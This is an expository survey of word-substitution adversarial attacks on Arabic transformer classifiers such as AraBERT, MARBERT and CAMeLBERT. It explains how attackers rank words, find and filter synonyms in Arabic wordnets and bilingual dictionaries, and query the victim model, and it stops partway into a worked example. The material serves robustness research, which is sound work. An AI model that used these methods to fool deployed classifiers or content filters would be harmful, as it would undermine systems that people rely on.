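# Word-substitution attacks on Arabic transformer models

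## What word-substitution attacks are, and what is particular about Arabic

A word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a text with near-synonyms so that a classifier changes its answer but a human reader would not. The classifier under attack is called the victim model, and the altered text is called an adversarial example. Researchers took the latter term from image recognition, where a change too small to see can make a model mislabel a picture. They build adversarial examples to test a classifier's reliability, and sometimes add them to its training data to make it more robust.

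*Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Arabic review that opens with the word for "exceptional" and goes on to praise a very comfortable hotel. The classifier rated the review Excellent. Replacing only the first word with *mumtāz*, which means "excellent", lowered the rating to Good.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give a formal definition. Let F be the victim model, X the original text and X′ the altered one. Then X′ is a valid adversarial example if

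F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

where Sim is a function that returns a number between 0 and 1 for how close two texts are, and ε is the lowest closeness the attacker accepts. They also set three requirements in words: people must still give the text the same label, they must judge that it means the same, and it must read naturally. While an attack runs, a program has to stand in for those human judgements, so a text can satisfy the formula and still fail the requirements.

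Attacks on text differ in the size of the unit they alter. Character-level attacks insert, delete or swap letters. For instance, *Adversarial examples in Arabic language* (Laatyaoui and Saber, 2026) exchanges letters that sound alike, such as the plain and the emphatic *s*, to imitate common spelling mistakes. Sentence-level attacks add, remove or paraphrase whole sentences. Word-level attacks insert, delete or replace words, and those that replace words are called word-substitution attacks. A spelling checker catches many character-level changes, as *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) points out, but it doesn't catch a substituted word that is spelled correctly.

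Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and its gradients, which show how the output would shift with a small change to each part of the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output. Jin and colleagues and Alshahrani and colleagues both work in the black-box setting, but they assume that the victim model returns a probability along with its label. Their method depends on this, because the attacker can tell from a falling probability that a replacement is working before the label changes.

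### The four steps of an attack

Word-substitution attacks share a scheme of four steps, which the attacker repeats word by word.

1. Rank the words. Each word gets an importance score, a number that says how much it contributes to the victim model's prediction, and the attacker starts with the highest.
2. Find candidates. The attacker collects possible replacements for the chosen word from a dictionary, from words with similar vectors, or from a masked language model, which is a model trained to predict a hidden word from its context.
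3. Filter them. Automatic checks throw out candidates that have the wrong part of speech or that move the meaning of the sentence too far.
4. Query the victim model. The attacker submits the text with each surviving candidate in place. If a candidate changes the label, the attack has succeeded. If none does, the attacker keeps the one that lowered the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

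Alshahrani and colleagues ran these steps on 1,000 randomly chosen texts from each of two datasets. They drew 50 candidates for each word from an Arabic masked language model, checked the part of speech with a tagger, and kept only texts with a similarity score of at least 0.80. The step an attacker can most easily skip is the first, ranking the words. *Attacking a Transformer-Based Models for Arabic Language* (Alshalan and Rekabdar, 2023) compares an attack that ranks the words with one that picks them at random, which measures how much ranking helps.

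The design comes from work on English. TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues presented in 2020, takes candidate replacements from word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together, then filters them with an English part-of-speech tagger and a sentence encoder. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept the ranking but used a masked language model to propose replacements that fit the surrounding sentence. A masked language model does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, since "good" and "bad" fit the same gaps, so Li and colleagues had to remove antonyms with a dictionary for sentiment tasks. Both attacks therefore depend on English resources at several steps, and anyone adapting them to Arabic has to find a counterpart for each.

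### The Arabic models

The victim models are nearly all encoders of the BERT type. An encoder is a transformer, a neural network that computes a vector for each piece of a text from all the other pieces. Developers first train it by masked language modelling, in which they hide some of the pieces of unlabelled text, typically 15%, and have it predict them. They then fine-tune it on labelled examples of a task such as sentiment analysis. Because models of this type learn to predict hidden pieces of text, an attacker can also use them to generate candidate substitutes.

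Antoun, Baly and Hajj (2020) trained AraBERT, the earliest Arabic encoder in these studies, on news articles and Wikipedia, nearly all of which are in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal written variety that Arab countries share. According to *A generative-informed neuro-symbolic framework for syntactic ambiguity resolution* (2026), versions 0.1 and 0.2 were trained on raw text, while versions 1 and 2 were trained on text in which a program called Farasa had split prefixes and suffixes from words. Alshahrani and colleagues attacked version 2 with candidate replacements from version 0.2, so the two models in their experiment divide Arabic words differently.

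Abdul-Mageed, Elmadany and Nagoudi (2021), in *ARBERT & MARBERT*, built MARBERT to handle the spoken dialects. They trained it from scratch on one billion tweets in MSA and dialects, though Alajmi and colleagues' description of it as an extension of AraBERT's approach to dialectal Arabic could suggest AraBERT with tweets added. Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues (2021), in *The Interplay of Variant, Size, and Task Type*, built the CAMeLBERT family, with separate models for MSA, dialectal and classical Arabic and a fourth, CAMeLBERT-Mix, for all three. They compared the models across 12 datasets and found that a close match between the variety of Arabic in the training text and in the task mattered more than the amount of training text.

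Two multilingual models serve as comparisons. Google's mBERT covers about a hundred languages, and its Arabic training text came from Wikipedia. *XLM-T* (Barbieri, Espinosa Anke and Camacho-Collados, 2021) started from XLM-R, a multilingual model trained on web pages, and continued its training on 198 million tweets that were not selected by language. The figures below come from Inoue and colleagues for the three Arabic models and from Abdul-Mageed and colleagues for the multilingual ones.

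| Model | Varieties of Arabic | Arabic training text | Arabic vocabulary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT v0.2 | MSA | 8.6 billion words | 60,000 |
| MARBERT | MSA and dialects | 15.6 billion words | 100,000 |
| CAMeLBERT-Mix | classical, MSA and dialects | 17.3 billion words | 30,000 |
| mBERT | MSA | 153 million tokens | 5,000 of 110,000 |
| XLM-R, the base of XLM-T | mostly MSA | 2.9 billion tokens | 14,000 of 250,000 |

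The last column matters for substitution because an encoder splits any word outside its vocabulary into fragments. mBERT has only 5,000 Arabic entries, so it splits many words that MARBERT stores whole.

### Features of Arabic that complicate substitution

Arabic builds most of its words from a root of consonants and a pattern of vowels. The root *k-t-b*, which has to do with writing, gives *katab* "to write", *kitāb* "book" and *kutub* "books". Prefixes and suffixes then mark features such as person, number and gender. A dictionary lists the lemma, the form without inflection, but a text contains inflected forms, so a synonym from a dictionary rarely fits a sentence unchanged.

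Clitics also complicate word substitution in Arabic. These are short words such as "and", "to", "the" or "his" that are written attached to a neighbouring word. *A Panoramic Survey of Natural Language Processing in the Arab World* (Darwish, Habash and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a single written word that means "and they will study it". *First Result on Arabic Neural Machine Translation* (2016) splits another, "and to his vehicle", into "and", "to", the noun *markaba* and "his". The letter that marks the noun's feminine ending changes when "his" follows. To replace *markaba* with *sayyāra* "car", an attacker has to detach three clitics, swap the noun, adjust its ending and reattach the clitics. The same swap in English changes only one word.

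Replacing an Arabic word can require changes to other words that agree with it. Arabic has two genders and three numbers (singular, dual and plural), and *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (2021) notes that verbs, nouns and adjectives all carry them. An adjective also takes the article when its noun does, so "the new book" is literally "the-book the-new". If an attacker replaces masculine *kitāb* "book" with feminine *riwāya* "novel", the adjective must become feminine too. A part-of-speech check like TextFooler's would pass this swap even if the adjective stayed masculine, because both words are nouns. Spelling does not reliably show gender either, since the masculine noun *khalīfa* "caliph" has a feminine ending.

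Ordinary Arabic text also leaves out the marks for short vowels, so the same letters can stand for different words. *Morphosyntactic Tagging with Pre-trained Language Models for Arabic and its Dialects* (2021) gives the example of *ktb*, which can be *katab* "to write" or *kutub* "books". *Camelira* (2022) reports an average of 12 possible analyses per MSA word out of context. Educated readers can usually tell which word is meant, but a program must determine this before it can look up synonyms.

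All of this describes MSA, which is no one's home language. Arab children grow up speaking a dialect, and the dialects differ from MSA and from one another in grammar and vocabulary. For example, "car" is *sayyāra* in MSA, *ʿarabiyya* in Egypt and *mōtar* in the Gulf. *The Arabic Generality Score* (Shaban and Habash, 2025) cites estimates that 37% to 67% of words differ between MSA and the dialects. The dialects also have no official spelling, and a single word may appear in more than 25 forms. Tools made for MSA are less accurate on dialects. Darwish and colleagues report that one leading analyser found the right part of speech for about 72% of words in Gulf Arabic and the right lemma for about 64%, against 96% for both in MSA. Much of the text in the attack studies comes from social media, so an attacker who filters candidates with MSA tools is often using them on varieties they don't suit.

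### Why Arabic counts as a low-resource language

Alajmi and colleagues put the number of Arabic speakers at over 334 million, and Abdul-Mageed and colleagues count about 400 million native speakers. Yet Alshalan and Rekabdar call Arabic a "low resources language" in their title, and Laatyaoui and Saber also class it as low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers that use the term and found little agreement on what qualifies.

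By some measures Arabic is well supplied with text. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020) sorted languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled text they have, with English and Spanish in the top class. *SIB-200* (2023), a dataset for topic classification, lists MSA in the top class too, but places Egyptian Arabic two classes lower and gives Moroccan, Tunisian and Levantine Arabic no class. *INCLUDE* (2024), a benchmark of regional knowledge, marks Arabic as a high-availability language. But *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that Arabic, the world's sixth most spoken language, appears in only about 0.6% of the pages in two 2025 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Even that share has been enough to train the encoders above on billions of words.

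Darwish and colleagues describe the shortage more exactly. They write that unannotated Arabic text is "quite plentiful", but that lexicons, programs that analyse word forms, and labelled data in the dialects and outside the news are limited. Many existing resources are incompatible with each other or have restrictive licences. Sentiment analysis is better supplied, with 17 labelled datasets gathered by Abdul-Mageed and colleagues, which may be why so many of the Arabic attack studies use that task. For word substitution, the lack of lexicons and tools matters most, because the second and third steps of an attack depend almost entirely on them. Alshahrani and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own work, because they had to rely on pretrained models for synonyms, grammar and similarity, and any weakness in those models passes into the attack.

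### Chronology and the claims to be first

The earliest Arabic attack that Laatyaoui and Saber list is from 2019, when Basemah Alshemali and Jugal Kalita added letters to adjectives so that they no longer agreed with their nouns. In 2021, the same pair exchanged letters that look alike, and another group shuffled the order of words to test AraBERT on reading comprehension. Laatyaoui and Saber, like Alshahrani and colleagues, classify the 2019 attack as character-level, but Alajmi and colleagues classify it as word-level. Both classifications are defensible because one added letter can change the gender of an Arabic adjective.

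Alshalan and Rekabdar published their substitution attacks on AraBERT and CAMeLBERT in September 2023. In February 2024, Alshahrani and colleagues presented theirs as the first word-level study of adversarial attacks in Arabic. The 2023 paper has a better claim to being first, but Alshahrani and colleagues did not cite it. They counted only two earlier Arabic papers, both by Alshemali and Kalita.

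Alajmi and colleagues followed in July 2026 with a comparison of AraBERT, MARBERT, CAMeLBERT-Mix, mBERT and XLM-T, all fine-tuned on the same collection of tweets. They call the work "the first of its kind" to evaluate the robustness of Arabic models, although their literature review describes both the 2023 and the 2024 paper. Their narrower claim, to be the first to try character-, word- and sentence-level attacks on Arabic and multilingual models together, is closer to what the study contributes. Its six attacks come from earlier work by Alajmi, Ahmad and others on Arabic spam filters. Two of the six substitute words. One takes its replacements from AraBERT, and the other replaces conjunctions with others of similar meaning.

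## Choosing which words to replace

Most words in a review have little effect on the label a classifier gives it, so an attacker who wants to change only two or three words has to find the ones that do. The four main methods are random choice and three that give each word an importance score: deleting each word in turn, using the model's gradients, and computing SHAP values, which come from game theory.

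The hotel review "الغرفة نظيفة والموقع ممتاز" (*al-ghurfa naẓīfa wa-l-mawqiʿ mumtāz*, "the room is clean and the location excellent") shows how they differ. It has four written words because Arabic needs no verb for "is" here and attaches "and" and "the" to the word that follows. Suppose a classifier with the labels Poor, Fair, Good and Excellent rates it Excellent.

### Random choice and deletion

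Choosing words at random requires no queries to the victim model. Half the words in this short review express an opinion, so a random pick has an even chance of being one of them. In a 20-word review with two such words, the chance is one in ten.

TextFooler, the English attack by Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the original label falls. Let Y be the label of the text X, F_Y(X) the probability that the model gives to Y, and X∖w the text without the word w. If the label is still Y after the deletion, the importance score of w is

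I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label to another one, Z, the formula adds the rise in the probability of Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

The table applies this to the hotel review. All the probabilities are invented.

| Text submitted | Excellent | Good | Label | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.55 | 0.35 | Excellent | |
| Without *mumtāz* "excellent" | 0.40 | 0.52 | Good | 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.32 |
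| Without *naẓīfa* "clean" | 0.38 | 0.36 | Excellent | 0.17 |
| Without *wa-l-mawqiʿ* "and the location" | 0.50 | 0.38 | Excellent | 0.05 |
| Without *al-ghurfa* "the room" | 0.53 | 0.37 | Excellent | 0.02 |

The attacker would start with *mumtāz*. Deleting *naẓīfa* lowers the probability of Excellent slightly more, but only deleting *mumtāz* changes the label, so only *mumtāz* gets the extra term, which moves it to the top. With only two labels, the extra term can never change the order, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and the term just doubles the scores of the words whose deletion already lowered the probability most. It can change the order in the work of Alshahrani and colleagues, who used TextFooler's formula on Arabic datasets with three and four labels.

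Deletion can also change what an Arabic sentence means. Without *naẓīfa*, the review reads "the room and the location excellent", so *mumtāz* seems to describe both, though correct grammar would then require a dual ending. The score for "clean" therefore partly reflects this new reading. An attacker can avoid the problem by replacing the word with an unknown-word placeholder instead of deleting it. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on English and found that they worked about equally well.

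### Gradients and SHAP values

A white-box attacker can rank the words without deleting any of them. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient of the loss (a measure of the model's error) for every word vector. Yoo and colleagues scored each word by the length of its gradient. A long gradient means that a tiny change to the word's vector would strongly shift the prediction.

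Gradients estimate the effect of a tiny change to a word's vector, but a synonym's vector may lie some distance away. That may be why deletion and the placeholder did at least as well as gradients in 12 of the 15 comparisons that Yoo and colleagues counted. An attacker can also use gradients to pick the replacement, but *Towards a robust deep learning framework for Arabic sentiment analysis* (2024) points out that following them directly can produce invalid words.

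SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses cooperative game theory to measure how much each word in a text contributes to the model's prediction. A word's SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when that word is added to the words already included, over every order in which the words could be added.

SHAP can rank words differently from deletion. Suppose the only players are the two adjectives in the hotel review, and removing both lowers the probability of Excellent to an invented 0.10. Adding *naẓīfa* first raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, and adding it second raises it from 0.38 to 0.55. Its SHAP value is the average of 0.30 and 0.17, or 0.235. The same calculation for *mumtāz* gives 0.215, so "clean" now ranks above "excellent". Deletion measures only the second case, in which the other adjective is still present and supporting the label. SHAP also has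 no extra term for a changed label.

Computing an exact SHAP value requires running the model on every possible subset of the review's words. This review has 16 subsets and a 20-word review has more than a million, so programs approximate the value.

| Method | Access needed | Cost of ranking n words | Cost for the four-word review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 0 queries | 0 |
| Deletion | label probabilities | n + 1 queries | 5 |
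| Gradients | weights | one pass forward and one back | the same |
| Exact SHAP | label probabilities | 2ⁿ queries | 16 |

Alajmi and colleagues ranked words using SHAP software set to mask one token at a time and leave the rest of the sentence in place. As they describe it, the procedure is closer to deletion than to the full average over all orders. They give no query count, but it should need about as many queries as deletion. They then sorted the values by magnitude. If that means absolute size, a word that counts against the predicted label can rank first, and weakening it would make the model more confident. TextFooler's score avoids this because it is negative for any word whose deletion raises the probability of the label.

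Ranking the words usually takes fewer queries than testing replacements. On English film reviews of about 20 words, TextFooler needed 166 queries on average against BERT. About 21 of these were for ranking words by deletion, and the rest were for testing candidate replacements.

### Written words, segments and pieces

Attacks on English text nearly always score written words. Attacks on Arabic text can also score segments (stems, prefixes or suffixes split off by a program such as Farasa) or pieces from the victim model's vocabulary. The choice of unit affects both the ranking and the computation it requires.

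If the unit is the written word, deleting *wa-l-mawqiʿ* removes "and", "the" and "location" together, so the score of 0.05 cannot show which of the three caused the change.

Full segmentation turns the four words into nine units: *al* + *ghurf* + *a*, *naẓīf* + *a*, *wa* + *al* + *mawqiʿ*, and *mumtāz*. Ranking them by deletion takes ten queries instead of five. The scores are more precise, but some reflect grammatical errors that the deletions create. Deleting the feminine ending of *naẓīfa* leaves a masculine adjective next to a feminine noun, so the probability may fall because of the error rather than because the ending matters to the sentiment. Endings also have no synonyms, so the attacker still has to work out which whole word to replace.

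Models split words into pieces differently, and when a word has several pieces, the attacker has to combine their scores. Yoo and colleagues averaged the gradients over a word's pieces. Adding them instead can change how the words rank. For example, if *naẓīfa* had two pieces with hypothetical scores of 0.14 and 0.02, its average would be 0.08 and its sum 0.16, so a one-piece word with a score of 0.10 would rank above it by average but below it by sum.

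The Arabic studies leave this step vague. Alajmi and colleagues segmented their tweets with Farasa, split the result into tokens with SentencePiece, and targeted the token with the highest SHAP value. They do not describe combining tokens into words. Alshahrani and colleagues call their unit a "token/word". Their victim model, AraBERT version 2, expects text segmented by Farasa, but they don't make clear whether they deleted words before or after segmentation. Two attacks with the same formula could therefore choose different targets in the same review.

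### What removing stopwords hides

Stopwords are frequent words such as "the" or "when" that many programs discard because they carry little content. TextFooler scores every word, then drops stopwords from its list of targets to avoid breaking the grammar. Alshahrani and colleagues removed stopwords before scoring, along with emojis and punctuation, to save computation.

Removing stopwords before scoring, rather than after, also changes the scores of the words that remain. Consider *al-ghurfa laysat naẓīfa*, "the room is not clean". If the stopword list includes *laysat* "is not", the scoring function receives only "the room clean", which is praise. The attacker then measures how much "clean" contributes to a positive prediction, although the full text that the model classifies is a complaint. The negation, probably the most influential word in the sentence, gets no score.

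A stopword filter would also delete a free-standing preposition such as *fī* "in" but miss attached words, such as the "and" and "the" in *wa-l-mawqiʿ*, unless a segmenter had already split them off.

There is some evidence that function words influence Arabic classifiers. In one attack, Alajmi and colleagues replaced only conjunctions, in order of SHAP value, and AraBERT's accuracy fell from 94% to 36%. MARBERT lost only 1.5 points, so the effect depends heavily on the model. Their printed example replaces *man* ("who") with *alladhī*, which also means "who" but is misspelled with an extra letter. If other replacements had similar errors, unfamiliar spelling may explain part of AraBERT's loss. Even so, a method that discards function words before scoring could not have revealed this weakness.

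### Evidence that ranking matters

Alshalan and Rekabdar ran the most direct test of ranking on Arabic transformers, attacking AraBERT and CAMeLBERT. Their Random attack reduced AraBERT's accuracy by 7% and CAMeLBERT's by 10%, while their Prioritized attack reduced AraBERT's by 44% and CAMeLBERT's by 40%.

Later papers describe the experiment differently. Alajmi and colleagues give the same figures for the random attack, assigning 7% to AraBERT and 10% to CAMeLBERT, but give 37% and 36% for the second attack. Subtracting the random-attack figures from 44% and 40% would give 37% and 30%, so subtraction doesn't explain both. The 44% and 40% figures come from Alshalan and Rekabdar's own abstract and are the ones to use.

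The accounts also leave the scoring rule unclear. Alajmi and colleagues call the second attack gradient-based, which would make it a white-box attack. Laatyaoui and Saber write that Alshalan and Rekabdar chose words "based on their weights", which could refer to importance scores or to the model's parameters. The abstract's only clue to the rule is the word "Prioritized". None of the three texts identifies the dataset, the source of the synonyms or the number of words replaced. The abstract also doesn't specify whether the losses are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy.

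The number of words replaced matters most, because the benefit of ranking depended on it in English experiments. Jin and colleagues compared selecting words by rank with selecting them at random, keeping the share of changed words fixed. On film reviews with 16.7% of the words changed, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% with ranking, but only to 68.3% with random selection. They found similar gaps in classifying news topics and in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

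Yoo and colleagues found much smaller gaps when an attack could continue through the whole text until it succeeded. In one set of attacks on BERT that took synonyms from English WordNet, deletion ranking succeeded on 54.3% of restaurant and business reviews and random order on 53.9%. With HowNet, another lexical database, the gap on the same reviews was larger, at 91.9% against 72.3%. Random order changed more words in both cases. An attacker who may try every word will eventually reach the influential ones, so ranking mostly reduces the number of words changed.

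Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, found the same pattern on film reviews. Under strict similarity filters, ranking by deletion succeeded on 17.0% of texts and random order on 16.8%. They attribute the small difference partly to a shortage of candidates, because the average word in their vocabulary had fewer than one neighbour similar enough to pass the filters. Without filters, both methods succeeded on nearly every text, but random order changed 20.2% of the words, compared with 16.4% for ranking.

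When Berger and colleagues chose the replacements at random, as well as the order in which words were replaced, success without filters dropped from 99.6% to 68.3%. In the Arabic study, Alshalan and Rekabdar's Random attack may also have differed from the prioritised one in more than the order of the words. If it also drew its synonyms at random, or changed fewer words, ranking would account for only part of the gap. Jin and colleagues' result would predict a gap that wide between two attacks that changed the same small number of words.

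Laatyaoui and Saber tested word ranking on Arabic book reviews. They altered or added one letter in one word per review, and scored each word by how much the model's prediction changed when the word was added to the text before it and to the text after it. The attack lowered accuracy by 2.24 points when it chose the highest-scoring word and by 1.20 points when it chose a word at random. Both versions made the same kind of edit, so the difference comes from the choice of word. But the attack changed the spelling of words instead of replacing them, and it targeted bert-base-uncased, a model pre-trained on English that they had fine-tuned on the Arabic reviews. The result supports ranking words in Arabic text, but it doesn't show how much ranking adds to synonym attacks on AraBERT or CAMeLBERT.

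## Finding replacements in Arabic dictionaries and wordnets

A synonym dictionary is the obvious place for an attacker to look for a substitute for a chosen word. The choice of dictionary can matter more than the ranking of the words. In Yoo and colleagues' attacks on English reviews, switching from WordNet to HowNet raised the success rate by more than ranking did.

The Arabic attack studies contain no such comparison, so the evidence on Arabic dictionaries comes mostly from the people who build and test them.

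An attack needs four things from a synonym resource:

- coverage, because a word without an entry has no candidates;
- separate senses, so that a word with several meanings doesn't bring in synonyms of the wrong one;
- a way from the inflected form in the text to the lemma, and back to the form that the sentence requires;
- dialect words, if the texts come from social media.

A wordnet groups lemmas into synsets, sets of words that share one meaning, and a word with several meanings appears in several synsets. *Toward a Better Localization of Princeton WordNet* (Freihat, 2025) distinguishes true synonyms, which can replace each other in any sentence, from contextual synonyms, which can do so in at least one. True synonyms are rare, so wordnets record contextual ones. For example, *ṭāwila* and *māʾida* can both mean a table with food on it, but a desk is not a *māʾida*. A shared synset therefore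 shows an attacker only that two words are interchangeable in some sentence, which may not be the one under attack.

### Arabic WordNet and its successors

Princeton WordNet, the English original, has about 117,000 synsets, according to *Towards Automated Arabic Synonyms Extraction* (Naser, 2025). Arabic WordNet began in 2006 as a translation of a small part of it. *Advancing the Arabic WordNet* (Freihat, Khalilia and colleagues, 2024) gives the sizes of the first three Arabic versions. Two much larger resources have followed.

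| Wordnet | Year | Synsets | How its makers built it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic WordNet 1 | 2006 | 9,618 | manual and semi-automatic translation from English |
| Arabic WordNet 2 | 2016 | 11,269 | semi-automatic additions to version 1 |
| Arabic WordNet 3 | 2024 | 9,576 | manual correction of version 1 |
| LughaNet | 2025 | 85,991 | bilingual dictionary, machine translation, word vectors |
| Arabic WordNet 4.1.0 | 2026 | 120,630 | translation by large language models |

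The early versions have especially few adjectives, which matter most in a sentiment attack. Version 1 has 6,558 noun synsets but only 446 adjective synsets, and version 2 has only 271.

They also contain many errors. For version 3, two translators and a linguist went through the 20,560 words in version 1, deleted 8,751 of them (43%) and added 2,726. Some of the deleted words were repetitions or needlessly fine distinctions of sense, so fewer than 43% of the words were false synonyms. Some entries were not words. Version 1 had a synset for "noise" with *ḍajīj* and *ḍawḍāʾ*. Version 2 added two strings that Freihat and colleagues could not find in Arabic dictionaries, and omitted the real synonym *ḍajja*. If an attacker inserted one of those strings into a complaint about a noisy hotel, the classifier might fail because it had never seen the string, and the failure would be weak evidence of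 how it handles synonyms.

After the corrections, version 3 has about 14,500 words in 9,576 synsets, an average of about 1.5 per synset. That average includes the word the attacker wants to replace, which means many synsets must contain no substitute.

*LughaNet* (Al-Edhari and Kahani, 2025) used automatic methods to build a larger wordnet, which covered 64% of the terms in a dictionary. *Arabic WordNet 4.0* (Abdo, 2026) is a new translation by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview of Open English WordNet, a continuation of Princeton's WordNet. Anthropic's Claude later translated another 10,807 synsets, most of them adjectives. *Arabic WordNet 4.1.0* (2026) now matches the 2024 English edition in size, so older descriptions of the Arabic wordnet as less than a tenth the size of the English one are out of date.

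It is unclear how many of the new synonyms are correct. Nizar Habash, a specialist in Arabic language processing, replied to Abdo's post *Arabic WordNet 4.0 Released* by asking for an error estimate and suggesting that 1,000 synsets be checked by hand. The notes to version 4.1.0 list eight validation checks, all passed, but give no error rate for the translations. Freihat argues that machine translation cannot serve as a linguistic reference until people have checked it.

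The larger wordnet, version 4.1.0, doesn't offer more synonyms for each meaning than version 3. Its 184,238 word-meaning pairs average 1.5 per synset, as in version 3. Some synsets are proper names, which have no useful synonyms. Open English Wordnet moved these into a separate resource in its 2025 edition, but the Arabic version follows the 2024 edition. An attacker who switches to version 4.1.0 will find entries for many more words, but often no replacements for them.

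### Synonyms from cycles in bilingual dictionaries

Researchers can also extract synonyms from an Arabic–English dictionary. They treat each word as a point in a graph and each translation as a link, then look for cycles, which are paths that return to the starting word. Suppose a dictionary links *mawqiʿ* to "location", "location" to *makān*, *makān* to "site", and "site" back to *mawqiʿ*. The cycle suggests that *mawqiʿ* and *makān* are synonyms, because two different English words connect them.

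Requiring a cycle removes some false matches. The Arabic *ʿayn* can mean a spring of water, and the English "spring" also translates *rabīʿ*, the season. If no second English word connects *rabīʿ* to *ʿayn*, there is no cycle, and the method doesn't pair them.

*Current Trends and Approaches in Synonyms Extraction* (2022) describes a two-step version that collects sets of candidates from the cycles, then merges the sets that share a translation. Jarrar and colleagues tested it in 2021 by reducing Arabic WordNet to translation pairs, with no grouping by meaning, and rebuilding the synsets from those pairs. The rebuilt Arabic synsets matched the originals with an F-measure of 82.3%, a score that combines precision (the share of the output that is correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers found). Output counted as correct if it matched Arabic WordNet, so restoring the errors that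 Freihat and colleagues later deleted also raised the score.

Ghanem, Jarrar and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark and Scoring Algorithm for Enriching Arabic Synonyms*, added a score for the strength of each synonym. For a candidate *c* and a synset S, it is

score(c) = θ₁P + θ₂Q

where P is the share of all the cycles found that contain *c*, and Q is the share of the words in S whose cycles contain it. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ add up to 1, and both are 0.5 when the search goes four levels deep.

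Their worked example starts from the synset {*rakiba*, "ride"}. The graph has ten cycles, and the candidate *imtaṭā* "to mount" appears in six of them, including cycles from both words of the synset. Its score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. The English word "sit" also appears in six cycles and scores 0.8, although it doesn't mean "ride", because the score measures how well a word is connected, which doesn't always match how close it is in meaning.

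Ghanem and colleagues also removed one word from a synset and checked whether the algorithm ranked it first among the candidates to fill the gap. They measured a word's frequency by the number of synsets that contain it. At four levels, the algorithm ranked the removed word first for 92.0% of words of average frequency, but only 62.0% of the least frequent ones. The test left out words that occur in only one synset, which have the fewest connections.

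SinaLab, the Birzeit University group that did this work, offers the algorithm as a free tool. *SinaTools* (2024) applies it to about 100 dictionaries and wordnets. The SynExtract function returns a word's synonyms with their scores, and SynEval scores words that the user supplies. An attacker could use SynExtract to find candidate replacements and discard those below a minimum score.

### How far linguists agree

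To test their scores, Ghanem and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 synsets from Arabic WordNet and about 3,000 candidate synonyms that their algorithm had found. After three training workshops and a practice quiz, four recent graduates in linguistics and translation separately scored every candidate. Each spent about 100 hours on the task.

The linguists scored words from 0 to 100. A word scored 100 if it had the same meaning, style and frequency of use, 50 if its meaning was close but it didn't serve the exact purpose, and 0 if it was unrelated. For a synset meaning "a union of political organizations", one linguist gave *ittiḥād* ("union") 100, *iʾtilāf* ("coalition") 80, and *jāmiʿa* ("league", though it now usually means "university") 60.

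The study measures disagreement between two sets of scores using mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE). MAE is the average gap between the scores. RMSE is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more.

| Comparison | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| One linguist with another | 16–22 points | 12–16 points |
| Algorithm with the linguists' average | 32 points | 27 points |

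SinaLab's *Synonyms Generator* page and its download page for the *Synonyms Dataset* both give 32% and 27% as the disagreement among the linguists. The paper's results show that these figures are for the algorithm and that the linguists disagreed with one another much less.

Even so, a typical gap of 12 to 16 points is enough to move a candidate from one category to another. One linguist might score it 70, which counts as the same meaning, and another 55, which counts as only close. The linguists were trained graduates working from shared guidelines, and ordinary readers might differ more. Whether an attack's replacement counts as a synonym therefore depends on who judged the pair and where they set the threshold.

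Ghanem and colleagues conclude that the algorithm behaves like a linguist, partly because its average score did not differ significantly from those of three of the four linguists. But two sets of scores can have the same average and differ for every word. The linguists' scores had a standard deviation of roughly 32 to 34 points, so a program that gave every candidate the linguists' average score would have an RMSE close to the algorithm's 32.

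The candidates also scored below 50 on average, so an attacker who accepted all of them would often change the meaning. Only 10 of the 500 synsets were for adjectives, so the benchmark barely tests words such as "clean" and "excellent".

### Testing a wordnet on whole sentences

Naser tested Arabic WordNet on a task closer to an attack. Naser and eight annotators built AraLexSubD, a dataset of 630 MSA sentences (470 general, 80 medical and 80 financial). Each sentence has one marked word and a list of acceptable substitutes, about four on average. Three linguists scored the substitutes on the scale of Ghanem and colleagues. Their scores differed by an RMSE of 17 to 19 points, so they evidently still disagreed when they could see the whole sentence.

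Naser looked up each marked word in an Arabic WordNet of about 10,000 synsets. The lookup returned at least one substitute from the annotators' list for only 28.7% of the words, and only 6.5% of all the words it returned were on the list. AraBERT, used as a masked language model, returned at least one listed substitute for 62.2% of the words, and 27.3% of all the words it returned were on the list.

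Naser gives two reasons for the wordnet's low figures. Many words had no entry, and for the rest, the program returned synonyms for every sense because it had no way to choose the one that fitted the sentence. A filter that compared the sentence before and after each swap raised the share of listed words from 6.5% to 10.5%. Version 4.1.0 should find more entries, but it would also return more wrong synonyms without a way to choose the sense.

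The figures partly understate performance, since the annotators could not list every acceptable substitute. They also overstate it, because Naser reduced all words to their lemmas before comparing them, so a substitute with the wrong ending still counted as correct. For English, *Swords* (2021) notes that the task also ignores inflection and that all the benchmarks list substitutes as lemmas. In Arabic, inflecting the substitute correctly is much of the work, and tests that compare only lemmas do not measure it.

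### A dictionary substitution step by step

Suppose an attacker wants to replace والموقع (*wa-l-mawqiʿ*, "and the location") in the hotel review "the room is clean and the location excellent".

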